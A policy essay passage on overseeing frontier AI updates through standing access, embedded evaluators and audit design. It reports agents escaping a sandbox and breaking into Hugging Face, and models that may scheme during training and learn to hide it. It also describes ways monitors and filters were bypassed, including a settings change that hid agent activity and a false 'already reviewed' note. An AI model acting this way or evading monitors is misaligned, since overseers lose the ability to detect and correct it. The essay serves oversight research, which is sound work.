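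The draw should happen after the developer has described the update. Otherwise, the developer could write a more careful report only for the updates it knows outsiders will examine. But a late draw could unexpectedly delay a launch by a month. Testing the selected updates after release would avoid the delay and still measure how often developers are wrong, though customers would already be using any dangerous model the test found.

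Random selection also needs a complete list of updates, because any unnamed change that a developer left off the list could not be selected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their second level of assurance to use statistical "signatures" to check that customers are using the same model the auditors examined. They estimate that this level would cost $1 million or more. The signatures might also reveal an unlisted change, but someone would have to keep checking them.

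Letting the tester choose the depth of each test would take that decision away from the developer, but a voluntary tester might hesitate to delay a valuable launch. METR admits that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report, including how readily it objected to redactions. With a trigger agreed in advance, like the ten-task rule for Model 12.3, the tester wouldn't have to argue for each delay.

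## Standing government access in place of one-off tests

The light test of Model 12.3 could start only because the developer announced the update and sent a build. Under standing access, the developer and the tester would agree once on access to current and upcoming models, and the tester could then examine each new version without negotiating again. The American and British institutes have had something close to this for safeguards. The most ambitious version places assessors inside the company, but all known trials of that arrangement have involved private organisations.

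### Four forms of standing access

Standing access can take at least four forms, and a tester could have several at once. Only the plan for assessors inside the company seems to have been published in detail, so the other columns describe simple versions.

| | Permanent connection | Versions from training | Automated tests on each build | Assessors inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | An account that stays open, with new models added before launch, with and without safeguards | Checkpoints at agreed points in training | A step in its release software that runs the tester's tests | Desks, company laptops and much the same access as its own risk staff |
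| What the tester sees | Answers, and perhaps written reasoning | How abilities and behaviour change during training | Scores and a sample of transcripts | Live systems, records and staff |
| How the tester learns of an update | A new entry in the list of models, or a changed result on a repeated test | It sees the update before training ends | Every build starts a run | From colleagues, meetings and logs |
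| What follows a bad result | A report to the developer | The developer can still change the training | The build waits until a person has reviewed it | A report to a senior safety official, then to the board |

A permanent connection mostly saves time, because the tester's software already works with the developer's systems. The tester can also repeat an old test on any day to check for unannounced changes. But the developer still decides which models to make available through the connection.

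Versions of a model saved during training can reveal problems that are hard to see in the finished model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that how often OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% of the time during one stage of training. They also relay Apollo's warning that a model may scheme more during training and then stop showing it, because it has learned to word its reasoning innocently.

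Suppose Model 13.1 deceives its user in 1% of test runs when training begins, 14% in the third week and 1% in the sixth. A tester who had only the final build would see no change since Model 13. With weekly checkpoints, the tester would see the rise and ask what happened in the third week, and whether the model had stopped deceiving people or had become better at hiding it.

Checkpoints are fairly easy to provide. The developer can offer them through the same kind of connection as a finished model and continue training while the tests run. A developer that doesn't want to share them could start by running the tester's questions itself.

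Automated tests suit small and unnamed updates because nobody has to decide whether each build deserves a test. The American and British institutes have already automated some of their attacks. Anthropic reports that the institutes built a system that repeatedly refines an attack, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. A tester could run such a system whenever a developer changed a filter. But the tests would have to run on the developer's computers, where the questions might leak into training data.

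### The embedded-assessment proposal

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research centre GovAI, published their plan for assessors inside companies in September 2026. Jacob Charnock had also led the work on the three levels of outside access. Under the plan, independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work, usually in the company's offices. The plan mainly concerns private evaluators, and governments would hear only about the most serious concerns.

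The argument for standing access is that some dangers arise long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

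The plan therefore concentrates on how companies use AI internally. Evaluators would start with three areas:

- **Monitoring:** whether the company's monitors cover its AI agents' important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and alert someone in time.
- **Containment:** which systems, data and computing power the agents can reach, and whether they can get around the limits.
- **Alignment:** whether models behave as intended during training and use, and whether current training methods will work on stronger models.

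Evaluators would study these by testing live systems, interviewing staff and reading internal records. They would compare the three kinds of evidence, since a written policy may differ from what staff do.

METR has tried this at two companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it didn't come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the monitors ignored it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, and Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

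After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, using AI assistance that cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Working inside a company helps, but assessors still depend on what the company has recorded and agrees to share.

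Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because findings about a fast-changing company soon go out of date. Where evaluators are too scarce for that, they would accept reviews that last until the evaluators have answered the agreed questions. A review with a fixed end date is easier to plan but may stop just as someone finds something. They compare four ways to decide when a review takes place:

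| Timing | What starts a review | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer and evaluator agree on one | Easy to arrange, so useful for a first trial | The developer may invite evaluators only when it expects good results |
| Periodic | The calendar, for example every three months | Evaluators can check earlier fixes and compare results over time | Updates can come and go between reviews, and the company can prepare |
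| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a major gain in ability, new tools or a serious incident | Scarce staff go where something has changed | Evaluators need the developer to report the trigger promptly |
| Unannounced | The evaluator, at a random time within an agreed period | Evaluators see normal working conditions | The company has little time to arrange vetting, equipment and supervision |

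METR's work at Anthropic was ad hoc, but a combination of periodic and event-based reviews looks more useful for updates. A point release with a new tool would trigger an immediate review, and the next periodic review would cover any series of small changes that had not individually triggered one.

Regulators supervise some other industries even more closely. American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and a federal banking regulator keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas AI evaluators would be there because the company had agreed to host them.

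The agreement would set the terms before work began. The company would have to grant requests for relevant information or give the evaluators a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings it merely disliked. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to a government body if the board fails to act, but acknowledge that this may be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary.

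The plan would not replace tests before release. Charnock and colleagues call those tests important but leave them out of the plan because testers can usually run them remotely. An evaluator could therefore spend months inside a company without measuring the next point release's hacking ability.

### How close governments have come

The closest public example of standing government access is the American and British institutes' repeated work on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that a note falsely claiming a person had already reviewed the material could bypass one early version of the filter entirely. Anthropic patched the flaw.

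UK AISI lost early access in September 2026 and regained it the next month, which showed how easily such an arrangement can be interrupted. No published agreement gives either government the right to access every build or checkpoints from training, or to place staff at the company, though unpublished terms may be stronger.

Companies have recently offered more to private assessors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that independent audits are a central part of the accord. The companies have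 since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the training or controls meant to make them, or their successors, behave as intended. At OpenAI's recent pace, four months would cover about two new main models and four named releases of any kind, so the team should be able to follow several updates through development.

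OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's description of its access as "scoped" partly supports his argument.

None of these arrangements is known to put government staff inside a company, but Anthropic has reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive hacking operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

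### A simulation of companies that game repeated audits

A company that repeatedly faces the same tests can learn to pass them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, built a simulation to compare ways of cheating and ways of auditing. They had in mind online platforms that report to European regulators, but an AI developer could use similar tricks when reporting on its updates.

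Each simulation has 12 rounds. In every round, the company has a true score between 0 and 1, which drifts slightly over time. It reports a score and the size of the sample behind it. The auditor checks only some rounds. When it does check, it learns the true score and flags the report if:

|reported score − true score| > 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the reported score and n is the sample size. The right-hand side allows for chance errors, which are larger in small samples. For a score of 0.5, the auditor accepts a gap of about 3 percentage points if the sample is 1,000, and almost 10 points if it is 100.

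Burnat and Davidson ran each combination 30 times. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor caught a company that added 5 points to its score.

| Audit schedule | Company cheats every round | Company cheats only when it expects no audit | Company cheats and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
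| An audit every third round | 2.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, with the dates disclosed | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught |
| An audit every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | Never caught | 2.0 |
| Two planned audits, then one every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never caught | Never caught |

The results in the middle column depend on the company knowing the dates. When Burnat and Davidson kept the four random dates secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs. Catching it took an average of 1.3 rounds when the company cheated every time and 2.1 when it tried to guess the dates.

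In another simulation, a company made five estimates of its score and reported the highest, which raised the reported score by about 4.5 points on average. An auditor who checked every third round noticed after 2.7 rounds, or after 4.2 under a stricter rule that reduced false alarms.

These results support including secret random checks and a minimum number of test runs in a standing agreement. If a developer knew the tester always repeated its hacking tests on the first Monday of the month, it could supply a more cautious build that day. It could also tighten usage limits until the tester had too few runs to detect a change. But a minimum would also flag an honest developer that had a good reason for allowing fewer runs.

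Secret checks work less well against rare cheating. If the company misreports in only one round of 12, four random checks will miss it two times out of three. If it misreports in three rounds, they will miss all three about one time in four.

A simulation like this can compare schedules, but it can't show how often real companies would cheat. Burnat and Davidson chose the company's strategies in advance, gave the company nothing to gain or lose, and did not fit the simulation to any real company's behaviour. Their auditor also learns the true score whenever it checks, whereas a tester examining an AI model gets only an estimate, and the model may recognise the test. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest can rule out serious deception by a company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

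### Secrets, costs and accidents

A connection that stays open all year gives attackers more time to break in than one that lasts four days. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who stole a tester's login might be able to copy a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a hidden weakness. They therefore favour bringing testers into the company's offices for the most sensitive work. There, the company can supply the laptops, log what testers do and screen what they take away.

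Assessors inside the company might learn more trade secrets, partly by overhearing conversations. A waiting period before they could join a competitor would help. For example, for a year after leaving their jobs, certain senior American bank examiners can't work for a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be able to go straight to a rival, so assessors under strong restrictions could in some respects be the smaller risk.

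Those precautions do less to protect a company or the public from the tester's own government. A government with a permanent connection to an unreleased model without safeguards could also use the model for hacking, and the NSA is responsible for both testing and spying. The developer could close access to such versions after each round of tests and log every request, but a government might resist letting a company watch its classified work.

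Cost is another problem. If a government placed six assessors at each of five developers, as Apollo is doing at OpenAI, it would need 30 people. The American centre's entire budget would amount to about $333,000 per assessor, and UK AISI would have to give up a lot of research to spare that many people.

Standing access would save some of this money because the two sides would not have to draft a new contract and connect their software for every release. Governments could also check things that change slowly less often, as Brundage and colleagues propose. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about a model cost the most to renew and that findings about who can approve or stop a launch cost less.

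More frequent tests would create more chances for an accident like the one in UK AISI's cyber tests. If each round of tests had a 1% chance of a serious escape, 40 rounds a year would have a 33% chance of at least one. A permanent facility with no open internet connection and staff who watched the agents as they worked would probably make each round safer than a new set-up assembled in a hurry for each release.

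Tests on a company's live systems can also set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Developers could label the evaluators' activity so that staff recognise it, but the company would then know when it was being tested and could behave better than usual during those periods.

### Independence from companies and governments

Assessors who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock et al. suggest rotating the assessors, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. With rotation, however, each new assessor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

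More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should not be able to shop around for a favourable auditor, and propose a body to oversee the auditors.

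Practice has been less independent than this. METR and Redwood Research could publish their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. A company could use a right that broad to hide an unwelcome finding, even if OpenAI had no such intention.

The proposed safeguards mostly address pressure from companies, so a government institute could satisfy them and still take orders from politicians. CAISSI's ties to the White House have already raised such concerns, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). With standing access, the centre's officials would know about coming models much earlier than they do now. An administration could use that knowledge to delay a company it disliked, or to warn a company it favoured about a rival's plans.

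For the United States in 2026, this seems a stronger objection than the risk of assessors becoming too friendly with their hosts. The best way to address it is to give a private organisation or a second government the same access and let it publish regularly. Either tester would then find it harder to leave out an important result without the other noticing.

But a second government can provide that check only if the first lets it in. A British assessor based at Anthropic could lose access under another US-first request, or under an order like the June one that barred foreign nationals from the company's newest models.

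Nuclear inspectors have worked under much greater mistrust. Countries under international safeguards can refuse individual inspectors, accompany the ones they accept and confine them to agreed points in a facility. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical means of verification, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare for verification. These ideas are sensible for the long term, but they wouldn't settle which government goes first in testing an update due for release next week.

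### Keeping a decision before launch

A one-off test usually produces findings shortly before launch, when the developer has to decide what to do about them. Continuous access can remove that decision point. The tester might raise a concern about one checkpoint, agree to look again at the next, and then find that the developer has already released the model.

Quarterly reports would not solve this, because at OpenAI's recent pace three named models could reach customers between reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings barely influence decisions.

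A standing agreement could preserve the decision by requiring a short exchange before each launch. The tester would send a dated statement listing the builds it had examined, its remaining concerns and the tests it had not finished. The company's safety official would have to reply in writing before the release. For a minor update, the statement might be one page. If the two sides agreed to publish the statement, the public would also have a much better record of what had been tested.

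### What would remain while access is voluntary

Standing access would remove many of the practical problems with one-off tests. Testers would get earlier notice and spend fewer days connecting software. They could study an early build in depth and still check the final one. Under the agreement, they could also keep access to the last tested version for comparison.

Standing access would help only partly with unnamed updates. Automatic tests could cover every build that a developer sent through its normal release process, but the developer might exempt an urgent change. More frequent tests of hacking and biology would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, though assessors inside OpenAI might have heard about the staff's doubts.

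The company could still release a model after a bad result, reduce the tester's access or refuse to take part. Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary assessments expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks that others avoid by staying out. They discuss offering developers an exit clause, which would let them block publication of the findings. That might persuade more companies to join, but it would let them hide the results the public most needed to see.

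Some laws now require outside scrutiny. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety rules. A company that hides its failures from the public would still have to give an auditor access. But OpenAI might release a dozen named models between two annual audits, and a compliance audit need not include testing any of them.

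Amodei has called for stronger powers, writing in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous AI releases by law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Under such a law, a company could no longer ignore a bad test result. Political control of the testers would also become more dangerous, because an official who could influence their findings could then decide which companies were allowed to release models.
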